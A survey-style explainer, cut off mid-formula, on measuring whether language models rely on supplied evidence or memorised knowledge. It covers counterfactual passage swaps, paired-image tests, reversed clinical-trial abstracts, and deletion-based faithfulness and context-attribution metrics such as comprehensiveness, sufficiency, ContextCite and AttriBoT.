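T5, an early language model, rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time after training on Natural Questions. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest version to at least 50% for the largest.

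The ratio leaves out every answer that is neither the original nor the substitute, and there were many of these. When a swap changed the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" from "The Crazy Chicken" to "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". The edit had plainly affected the model's answer, but the model gave neither the substitute nor its original answer.

Longpre and colleagues then retrained the model with altered passages added to its training data, and with the substitute as the correct answer.

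| Test questions | Memorisation ratio, before and after | Accuracy on unaltered passages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| New, with answers seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| New, with new answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| News questions from another dataset | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

The model improved on new answers and on news, which shows that it had not merely learned to repeat odd names. Its accuracy fell only on the training questions, presumably because it no longer relied on memorised answers. For new answers, the ratio was very small from the start, so most of the memory that competed with the passages came from the question-answering training.

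Today's models have memorised far more knowledge than earlier ones. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on prompts that assert, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital. Replacing the bare assertion with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that made the same claim raised the probability of the planted answer in every model. Rewording the question could shift a model's rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. The follow rate, the share of cases in which a model gives the answer that the altered evidence supports, therefore depends partly on how the prompt is written.

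They also found small models that rarely answered from memory when asked who wrote a book, but these models hadn't memorised the authors. Following a passage shows that a model puts evidence above memory only if the model has memorised the fact.

### Two pictures, one question

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to images. It has 687 pairs of images, and the two images in each pair share a question but differ in one detail that changes the correct answer. The detail may be the number of objects, a printed value, a position, or a rule such as the axis of a mirror. Computer templates produced 515 of the pairs from scratch, and the other 172 use edited images from a mathematics benchmark.

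Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both images correctly. The collapse rate is the share of pairs in which it gives the same answer to both images, counting only pairs in which it gets at least one right. A model that ignored the images would always give the same answer to both, so its pair accuracy would be zero and its collapse rate 100%. Zhu and colleagues tested 24 models in May 2026, sending the two images separately.

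| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 50.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.5% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% |

Grok 4.3 solved more pairs than Kimi K2.6 but repeated its answer six times as often, so the collapse rate measures something that accuracy doesn't. The rate can make a model look better than it is, though, because a blank reply never counts as a repeat. This lowers the rate for any model that often runs out of tokens before answering.

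A model's answer could also change because the model is unstable. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues also made placebo edits of the same size. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the placebo edits. For GPT-5-mini the figures were 81% and 40%, so a good part of its apparent responsiveness was unrelated to the evidence.

On some of the templates, the collapse rate fell as Zhu and colleagues changed more of the elements that mattered. A model that repeats its answer may therefore have missed a small edit rather than ignored the image, and they acknowledge that the test can't distinguish the two. Five models that other groups had trained to zoom in on or otherwise manipulate images, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, still had collapse rates of 43% to 53%.

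A model's earlier answer can also interfere. In a variant of the test, the model answered a question about the first image and then got the edited image in the same conversation. Qwen3.6-Plus kept its old answer in 39.2% of cases, compared with a collapse rate of 6.8% when the images came separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate barely changed, and GPT-4o's fell from 50.6% to 13.2%. The rates for the two setups use slightly different denominators.

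Zhu and colleagues also used the idea as a training reward. For each answer the model writes, they compute how much its token probabilities would shift if noise partly obscured the region that matters. They rank the eight answers to each question by this shift and add a bonus of between −0.10 and +0.10 to the ordinary reward for being correct. The collapse rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged equally over the four categories of edit, was 48.8% before training, 44.1% after training for correctness alone, and 42.6% with the bonus. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training. The experiment was a single run on one model. The bonus rewards any shift in the probabilities, so it can't teach the model which new answer is right.

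### Clinical trials with reversed results

A stronger conflict arises when the model may recognise the document. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) gave three models the abstracts of 250 cancer trials from seven major journals and asked whether each trial had met its main goal. They then edited each abstract to reverse the result, changing as little else as possible. In a further version, they added the paper's real DOI, a permanent publication identifier that still pointed to the original result.

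| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Reversed abstract | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Reversed abstract and real DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The last two rows give accuracy against the reversed result. Always answering "positive" would score 0.58 on the original trials. The models followed the altered text almost every time. The real DOI changed accuracy by about one percentage point, or two or three trials, in two of the models.

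That small effect is weak evidence that memory doesn't interfere, because the DOI alone gave the models so little information. It may not have triggered memories of particular trials, since a DOI also identifies the publisher and often the journal, and some journals may publish more positive results. The titles are a better test, because a title alone was enough for 79% to 88% accuracy, and Windisch and colleagues had to change only 13 of the 250 titles. So in nearly every case, the models overrode whatever the original title suggested.

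Two of the models did slightly better on the reversed abstracts than on the real ones, perhaps because the edited sentences stated the outcome more plainly than the originals did. Windisch and colleagues note that their edits produced blunt contradictions, and that users are more likely to supply evidence that is incomplete or only subtly inconsistent.

### Following evidence that deserves doubt

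In that study, following the altered abstract was the correct response. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior alarming in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. Their dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, each with the clinical trials that experts used to answer it. They replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. For example, a model might read trials comparing a bowling ball or mustard gas with a standard drug. It could answer that the outcome was higher, lower or no different, or that it was uncertain.

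Without the trials, the nine models were more often uncertain about the strange treatments. With the trials, they answered much as they had for the real ones, and their answers about toxic substances were similar to those about made-up words. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, the strange treatments raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. Up to 80% of responses about toxic substances gave no sign that the model had identified a problem. Some models identified the problem but explained it away, including one that reinterpreted a SIM card as a flat, possibly absorbable material.

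A model should accept trials that report the effects of a made-up drug such as "blirbex", because real new drugs also have unfamiliar names. A high follow rate is therefore good for made-up words, but the same rate for mustard gas suggests that the models weren't judging the evidence at all.

This result has limits. The questions begin with words such as "Given these studies", so a model that reports what the studies found has arguably done what the user asked. Mo and colleagues don't prescribe how models should respond to every altered study. The two closed models among the nine tested were the small GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the paper describes all nine as frontier models, and stronger models have appeared since. Mo and colleagues also tried two methods on two small open models: having another model flag suspicious evidence, and having the model answer from memory first.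 Both methods made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still mostly accepted the trials.

### A fixed rule or a judgement of credibility

One view is that a model should always follow the evidence it was given. Longpre and colleagues normally expect this of a system that retrieves documents, because users can then trace an answer to its source and the system can keep up with changing facts. Some datasets build the rule into their labels. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), for example, swaps the answer in a passage for a random entity of the same type and marks the new entity as correct. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) also take it as given which passage the model should follow.

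The best argument for the rule is that a model can't always distinguish a false document from a true one that contradicts outdated training data. If a model learned in training that Alex Chriss is PayPal's CEO, a genuine press release naming Enrique Lores as CEO and a forged one naming somebody else both contradict what it learned. If it followed its training whenever a document disagreed, it would reject the updates that retrieval should supply.

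The case against the rule is that some evidence is absurd and some sources are hostile. Longpre and colleagues replaced Saint Peter with the United Nations in a text about the gates of heaven, and wrote that a model may have good reason to doubt it. T5 did resist some swaps of this sort. On questions like those in its training data, it kept its original answer at least 83% of the time when a name or other text replaced a date or number.

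The alternative is to weigh evidence by the reliability of its source, and probability theory gives a standard for this. Suppose a source picks option X on a four-option question and is right with probability r. If X is correct, the source picks it with probability r. If another option is correct, it picks X with probability (1 − r)/3, assuming that it chooses evenly among the wrong options. The odds of X should therefore change by a factor of

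3r ÷ (1 − r)

If a source is right 70% of the time, the factor is 7. A reader who gave X a 5% chance beforehand should raise it to 27%, which still leaves X more likely to be wrong than right. If a source is right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance, the factor is 1 and the reader should ignore the source.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared small models with this standard. As the stated accuracy of the source rose from 5% to 95%, the log odds should have risen by 5.89. They rose by 1.46 in Qwen 3.5-2B and by 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt said the source was never right or was maliciously trying to mislead them. They moved away from the answer when the prompt said a professor had ruled it out, so they could process an explicit negative hint. These models have only about two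 billion parameters and the hints were single sentences, so the figures may not apply to large models reading whole documents.

However, making models larger may not be enough to fix the problem. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that bigger and newer models were better at moving towards true answers, but no better at accounting for the source's reliability. How much the models changed their answers correlated at only 0.03 with a source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. This was partly because the models misjudged which sources were reliable. Their changes tracked their own ratings of the sources much more closely than the external ratings. Even accurate ratings would not settle every case. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out that a source's credibility depends on the claim, so a single overall score is too crude.

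Sometimes the user wants the model to reason from a false premise. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to accept this premise and still recall from training that the tower is in Paris. On yes/no questions about causes, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did little better than chance when the premise contradicted what they had learned in training. The models in MedCounterFact accepted far stranger claims, perhaps because the trials there stated the answer at length, so the models didn't have to work out a further step from memory.

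Weighing credibility seems the better goal for a system that reads the open web, but the fixed rule is much easier to test because each altered passage then has one correct answer. The two goals conflict less if the model reports what the document states without endorsing it. Ho and colleagues count an answer such as "the document states that..." as following the passage, provided the model doesn't go on to deny it, but they count an objection as a failure to follow. When a passage claimed that the BBC had developed macOS, Llama replied that this was a mistake and named Apple. Llama had evidently read the passage, since it would not otherwise have mentioned a mistake. A model can therefore have a low follow rate because it reads the evidence and rejects it, and an audit that records only the final answer would confuse this with ignoring the evidence.

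### Flaws in the swap itself

An edit can leave traces that affect a model's answer. Longpre and colleagues judged the replacement grammatical in 84% of their altered passages, compared with 98% for the originals, and in only 16% when they deliberately used the wrong type of entity. If a model fails to follow an edit because the text reads oddly, the result reflects how it handles odd text rather than evidence. Clumsy edits can also raise the follow rate by making the altered words stand out. The VisualFLIP pairs drawn from templates avoid this problem because the computer renders both images in the same way, but the edited pairs rely on manual inspection alone to catch such traces.

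An edit may also contradict the rest of the document. Ho and colleagues describe a test set that replaces an entity only at its first mention. One edited passage introduces "autonomic" motor neurons, then lists the types of somatic ones. A model that answers "somatic" may have relied on memory, or it may have read the whole passage and followed what most of it says. Replacing every mention helps, but facts elsewhere in the text can still reveal the original. *MemoReason* (2026) tested reasoning over documents in which fictitious entities replaced a growing share of the real ones. Accuracy fell as the share approached half, then partly recovered as the documents became wholly fictitious. Mixing real and fictitious entities seems to make documents harder to reason over, so a poor score on a lightly edited one doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on memory.

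Finally, an edit can be too weak to change the correct answer. When Longpre and colleagues marked the answers in the altered passages by hand, they chose the intended substitute 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the original answers in unaltered text. Where they did not choose the substitute, a model that kept its old answer or gave a third one may have used the passage as well as a person would.

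## Comprehensiveness and sufficiency: scoring explanations by erasing text

Deleting text is easier than swapping it, because nobody has to write a replacement that fits the rest of the document. The two best-known deletion scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, come from research on judging explanations of a classifier's decisions, which is a different problem from testing whether answers depend on evidence.

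The explanation here is a rationale, the part of the input that supposedly led the classifier to its label. For a positive film review, it might be the words "engrossing" and "never boring". Some classifiers select a rationale before predicting a label. More often, a separate attribution method gives each token an importance score, and the highest-scoring tokens become the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER to measure both the plausibility and the faithfulness of rationales. It includes seven datasets in which people marked the rationales, covering material such as film reviews, claims to fact-check and reports of clinical trials.

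### The two scores

Let x be the full text, r the rationale and ŷ the label that the classifier chose after reading the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without r)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r alone)

If the classifier relied on the rationale, its confidence should fall a lot when the rationale is removed and very little when everything else is removed. A good rationale therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a high score means that the rationale was not sufficient. Either score is negative if the classifier becomes more confident after the deletion.

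Both scores depend on how many words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues either set this number to the average length of the human rationales in a dataset, or repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. In the invented example below, a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a review of 100 words.

| Top-ranked words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability from them alone | Sufficiency |
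|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.24 | | 0.13 |

Removing the top word barely lowers the classifier's confidence, because the review contains other praise. Removing the top ten words lowers it much more, and those ten words alone bring the classifier close to full confidence.

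### Comparison with an empty text and a random rationale

Whether 0.24 is a large fall depends on how far the probability could have fallen. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.45 when the input is empty. The whole review then adds only 0.50. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) calls this amount the null difference and uses it to normalise both scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, use a version that, apart from a rule that sets negative falls to zero, amounts to

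normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness ÷ null difference

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency ÷ null difference

In the example, these are 0.48 and 0.74, and higher values are now better for both. The second formula is the same as Xia's share of the available gain, with the rationale replacing the retrieved passages and the full text replacing the annotated evidence.

A random selection of words can also score well, because deleting half of a review at random removes some of the important words. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained a classifier on Yelp reviews of businesses and explained its decisions with DeepLift, which compares the network's activations with those for an empty input. Normalised comprehensiveness was 0.16 on other Yelp reviews and 0.23 on film reviews, but the score for random rationales rose by the same amount, from 0.12 to 0.19, so the increase doesn't show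 that the explanations were better on unfamiliar material. In another test, random rationales scored 0.27, higher than DeepLift (0.25) and the classifier's attention weights (0.22), which reflect how much the network draws on each token.

Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, therefore divide each score by the score of a random rationale. A result of 1 means the rationale is no better than a random one. If random rationales in the film review example had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.20, the result would be 0.48 ÷ 0.20, or 2.4.

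### Single words, changed labels and partial erasure

To compute leave-one-out correlation, a researcher deletes each token separately, records the fall in confidence, and correlates these falls with the importance scores. This takes one run of the model per token and needs no cut-off for the length of the rationale.

Decision flips measure whether the label changes. One version counts how many of the top-ranked tokens a researcher must erase before the classifier's label changes. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) erases tokens in steps of 5% of the text's length to save computation. Another version reports the share of inputs whose label changes. Flips are easy to understand but coarse. With two possible labels, a fall in the predicted label's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't count as a flip.

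In these tests, a token is either present or absent. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) introduced soft erasure, which randomly masks part of each token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) by an amount that depends on the token's importance. A token with an importance of 0.8 would keep about 80% of its vector in the sufficiency test and lose about 80% in the comprehensiveness test. One motive was to use all the importance scores, since full erasure treats every token in the rationale as equally important.

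Soft and full erasure can lead to different conclusions. In a 2024 comparison by Zhao and Aletras, explanations of a French RoBERTa model had a comprehensiveness of 1.51 times the random score with full erasure, compared with 1.055 times for the multilingual XLM-R. With soft erasure, the two were nearly equal, at 1.095 and 1.099.

Soft erasure is also biased toward attribution methods that give high importance to most words, because these methods keep most of the text in the sufficiency test. Huang and Chan (2026) found this bias in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* while scoring explanations of Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. Random importance scores kept 80 words on average, while attention and four gradient-based methods kept between 17 and 21. Random scores also did better on soft sufficiency, with 0.132 compared with at most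 0.089 for the other five. To correct the bias, Huang and Chan raise each method's importance scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words.

### Three reasons for a low score

Suppose a classifier checks the claim "Enrique Lores runs PayPal" against a short article and gives "supported" a probability of 0.90. An attribution method highlights one sentence. Erasing that sentence lowers the probability to 0.88, so comprehensiveness is only 0.02. The invented numbers below show three situations that would give this score.

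| Situation | Without the highlighted sentence | Highlighted sentence alone | No text at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method highlighted the wrong sentence | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Another sentence also names Lores | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| The classifier already knew the answer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Only the first case is a fault in the explanation. In the second, the classifier may well have used the highlighted sentence, but a duplicate makes up for its loss. In the third, no sentence in the article could have scored well. Comprehensiveness is the same in all three, so the researcher can find the cause only by also running the classifier on the highlighted sentence alone and on an empty text.

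Even these extra runs can mislead. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, describe two sentences that are identical except that one ends in "good" and the other in "bad". A classifier labels the first positive and the second negative, so the last word is the correct rationale for both. Deleting that word makes the sentences the same. If the classifier labels what remains as positive, only the second sentence's label changes, and the rationale seems wrong for the first. Instead of deleting the highlighted features, Ge and colleagues replace them with other values and check whether the label changes. The third row of the table is also ambiguous, because a classifier that answers "supported" without any text may still use the text when given it, as RoBERTa mostly did in Srikanth and Rudinger's test.

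ERASER reports a low comprehensiveness score that is hard to explain. On reports of clinical trials, attention weights matched the human rationales far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014 on a measure of ranking quality), but their comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as random. The words with high attention weights may have looked right without influencing the classifier. The classifier may also have made little use of the reports, since it performed poorly on the task, with an F1 score of 0.429, and the best of the other attribution methods reached a comprehensiveness of only 0.046.

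### From scoring an explanation to scoring a model

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency evaluate an explanation using the label the model predicted, whether or not it was correct, so a classifier that is always wrong can still have explanations that score well. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) likewise treats the model's original predictions as the correct answers when it measures how far F1 falls after a deletion.

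Comparing these scores between models is risky because a perfect explanation can score differently on different models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with models simple enough to check by hand. One adds up four inputs with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another uses 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The weights are the true importance scores. Deleting the inputs in order of importance and averaging the total drop in output after each deletion gives 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies on fewer inputs.

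The best possible score also depends on how a model combines its inputs. In an example from Edin and colleagues, it is 0.6 if either of two inputs is enough to produce part of the output, as with duplicated evidence, and 0.925 if both are needed. In real classifiers, they found that the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset, so 0.25 would be an excellent result for the first and a poor one for the second. They also found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared raw scores across models. To correct for this, they rescale each score using the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion could produce for that model and input.

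That helps in comparing explanations, but someone auditing a model wants the information that the rescaling removes. The null difference raises the same problem. Suppose that deleting a sentence lowers one model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.55 and another's from 0.90 to 0.88, and that deleting the whole text would lower them to 0.20 and 0.86. Normalised comprehensiveness is 0.50 for both, but the raw falls of 0.35 and 0.02 show that the first model depends on the text and the second hardly does.

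To use comprehensiveness to measure how much a model depends on the evidence, a researcher has to choose the evidence in advance, without using an attribution method, and delete the same evidence for every model. If an attribution method chose the text, a low score could mean either that the method chose the wrong text or that the model didn't depend on the evidence.

Rationales marked by people are an obvious choice of text to delete, but they have to be complete. Annotators often stop once they have marked enough to justify the label, so deleting what they marked leaves other evidence in place. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive annotations for some of their test items. Some labels may have no passage that counts as evidence. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* reports that, in a set of online comments labelled for personal attacks, the rationales for harmless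 comments were barely more informative to the model than an empty text. This makes sense, since no particular phrase in a polite comment shows that the rest contains no insult. The scores also kept fluctuating during training after the model's accuracy had stabilised, so a small difference between two models could depend on when training stopped.

### Rankings that depend on the metric

Most early comparisons used small classifiers that are now mainly of historical interest, but the disagreements they revealed concern the metrics. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, scored six attribution methods in several ways. These are their results for BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences.

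| Attribution method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Leave-one-out correlation | Adversarial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

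The last column shows Manna and Sett's own test. They changed words in a sentence until the classifier chose a different label, then measured how much the order of importance changed, assuming that a different decision must have had different reasons. The plain gradient method, which measures how strongly a tiny change to each token would affect the output, does better than gradient × input on all three deletion scores but far worse on this test. A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because by the test's formula, random importance scores would average about 0.5, well above the plain gradient's 0.17. Manna and Sett present it only as a test that a faithful method must pass.

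LIME does well on every measure here and had the highest comprehensiveness on six of ERASER's seven datasets. On FEVER it scored 0.212, compared with 0.037 for attention and 0.034 for random rationales. But LIME works by deleting random words, recording the model's output and fitting a simple model to the results. Deletion scores may therefore favour LIME partly because they measure nearly the same effect it is fitted to.

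In other cases the scores hardly distinguish the methods. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) compared 13 method variants on an NLI task. All had an average comprehensiveness between 0.278 and 0.316 when they explained the model's top prediction. The standard deviation across variants was 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency, compared with 0.25 for a test of whether a method gives similar importance to matching words in two translations of the same sentence. Zaman and Belinkov attribute the narrow range to noise from unnatural inputs. They prefer the translation test, but it measures consistency, so a method that always highlighted the nouns would pass without reflecting the model's reasoning.

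### Applying the scores to generated text

A classifier has a fixed set of labels, but a language model can express the same content in many ways, so a researcher has to decide what counts as the same answer before measuring the effect of deleting text. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, asked models to write short biographies from lists of facts, then tried to identify the facts that a chosen sentence was based on. They removed the selected facts, or kept only those, and had the model write the biography again.

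Their scores measure how much of the sentence survives, so low comprehensiveness and high sufficiency are good, the reverse of the ERASER convention. The overall score is the gap between the two. They measured survival in three ways: whether the new biography entails the old sentence according to an NLI model, how similar its closest sentence is to the old one, and how probable the old sentence is as a fixed answer. The table gives the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B.

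| Way of selecting the facts | Entailment | Similarity | Fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgement | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Rezaee and colleagues' method | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama's judgement of its own output | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

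Simple word matching is far ahead on the fixed answer and near the bottom on entailment. Rezaee and colleagues prefer entailment because it allows for rewording, but their version forces a choice between "entails" and "contradicts". Neither option is correct for a biography that omits a fact, so its score may be arbitrary. This could be one reason much of the sentence seemed to survive after they removed the matching facts (0.542 on a scale from 0 to 1). They suggest another reason, which is that the model can supply plausible text from memory.

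The gap also depends on how many facts a method selects. Removing a small random selection leaves most of the list in place, while keeping only that selection leaves very little, so its gap is negative. A random selection of most of the facts would probably have a positive gap. The methods in the table could select different numbers of facts, so small differences between their gaps are hard to interpret.

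Huang and Chan control for this amount in their comparison, which covers both classification and open-ended writing. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both Llama and Mistral, but no method led on sufficiency. For one of the two models, the comprehensiveness result depends on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions; averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM ranks fourth of eight methods. Scores on BoolQ reached 2.4, which means partly masked text changed the output more than completely masked text did. Most methods beat random importance scores on sufficiency only when at least half of the text remained.

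Other recent work reduces the results to a single number. *Noiser* (2025) adds soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency together, which can hide a disagreement between them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes input in order of importance and tracks the probability of the original output. Its method outperformed a simpler method in all 40 comparisons on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, by 11% on average, but all 40 used deletion-based metrics.

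*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead checked its metrics against an outside criterion. It applied sufficiency and necessity to chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and compared two models whose order of faithfulness could be predicted from what their reasoning acknowledged. The models differed significantly on every metric, but one necessity score, computed by blocking the model's attention to parts of the text, ranked them in the wrong order.

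## Context attribution: finding which passages an answer rests on

In context attribution, the researcher scores every passage in the prompt, whether a document, a paragraph or a single sentence, by how much it raised the probability of the model's answer. Comprehensiveness differs in that it scores a piece of text already selected.

The most direct method is leave-one-out. If C is the full set of passages, q the question and R the answer the model gave, then

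score of passage s = log p(R | q, C) − log p(R | q, C without s)

This is a fixed-answer score. For the reading model in the PayPal example, the press release scores 1.79 nats, and four unrelated passages in the same prompt would each score about zero.

Leave-one-out takes one run of the model per passage, plus one with the full prompt. Five passages need only six runs, but a long article split into sentences can need hundreds.

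### ContextCite: learning from random deletions

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) delete about half of the text at a time instead of one sentence. The method has five steps:

1. Keep each sentence with a probability of one half and delete the others.
2. Give the model the shortened text and record the probability p of its original answer.
3. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). This is the logit transform.
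4. Repeat with new random subsets.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its attribution score.

Step 3 converts probabilities to log-odds because a probability can't exceed 1. If one sentence alone raises the probability to 0.90, a second can add at most 0.10, however informative it is. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the effects of different sentences are more likely to be additive.

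The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits the problem because few sentences usually matter. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time, only a handful changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. In theory, when few sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows with k × log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the number in the text. In one example, 32 runs were enough to explain a statement about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, two of which received nearly all the weight.

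Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. First, they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. Second, they deleted random sets of sentences, added up the scores of those that remained, and checked whether these sums ranked the resulting probabilities correctly. They used Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on two sets of questions and a set of news articles to summarise. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out, and more runs (up to 256) could improve it further. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

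No method can beat leave-one-out when the test deletes only one sentence, because the test measures exactly what leave-one-out computes. Other methods can beat it when the test deletes several sentences that back each other up.

The saving depends on the length of the text. HotpotQA contexts average 42 sentences, so 32 runs save little there. In TyDi QA, where the context is a whole Wikipedia article, the average is 166 sentences and the longest article in the sample had 872.

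Neither method handles statements that follow from earlier statements in the answer. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age depends on the source text, but the birth year is already in the answer when the model writes the age. Deleting the source sentence therefore hardly changes the probability of "34", and the age appears not to depend on the source.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

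*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates the leave-one-out score by combining several shortcuts. Its main target was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

One way to make the method faster is to store and reuse computation. Deleting the thirtieth sentence doesn't change the model's internal results for the first 29, so they don't have to be computed again. This halves the work in theory and made the method 1.6 times faster in practice, with almost no change in the scores.

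Another way to reduce the computation is to delete whole paragraphs first, then score single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. On HotpotQA, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. For a text of ten paragraphs with five sentences each, the model processes 50 × 49 = 2,450 sentences in plain leave-one-out. Deleting each paragraph in turn takes 10 × 45 = 450. Testing the ten sentences of the two highest-scoring paragraphs, with only those paragraphs in the context, adds 10 × 9 = 90. The total is 540, about 4.5 times less.

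Having a small model of the same family score the large model's answer reduces computation the most. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter version correlated at 0.88. The smallest model needs about 70 times less computation, so combining it with the paragraph shortcut would cut the computation in the example by a factor of more than 300.

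Liu and colleagues report speedups of that size. When they compared the resulting rankings with the sentences that HotpotQA's annotators had marked as important, ranking quality was only 10% lower than with exact leave-one-out. But the approximations matched the large model's own scores less closely than they matched the annotators' choices, and for an audit the model's own scores matter more. A small model also stores fewer facts. If the large model could answer without the passage and the small one couldn't, the small model would give the passage a high score that the large model's behaviour doesn't justify. A proxy therefore seems risky for finding out whether a model answered from memory.

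These shortcuts come with no guarantee of accuracy. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that has one. The method gives each token a number from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully suppressed), which is applied through the model's attention. It uses derivatives to measure how the answer's score responds to small changes in these numbers in random directions, then extrapolates to estimate the effect of full suppression. Finally, it computes the exact value for the few tokens whose estimates look least reliable.

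To get every score within an error of ε, the method needs a number of runs proportional to

√log(1/ε) ÷ ε

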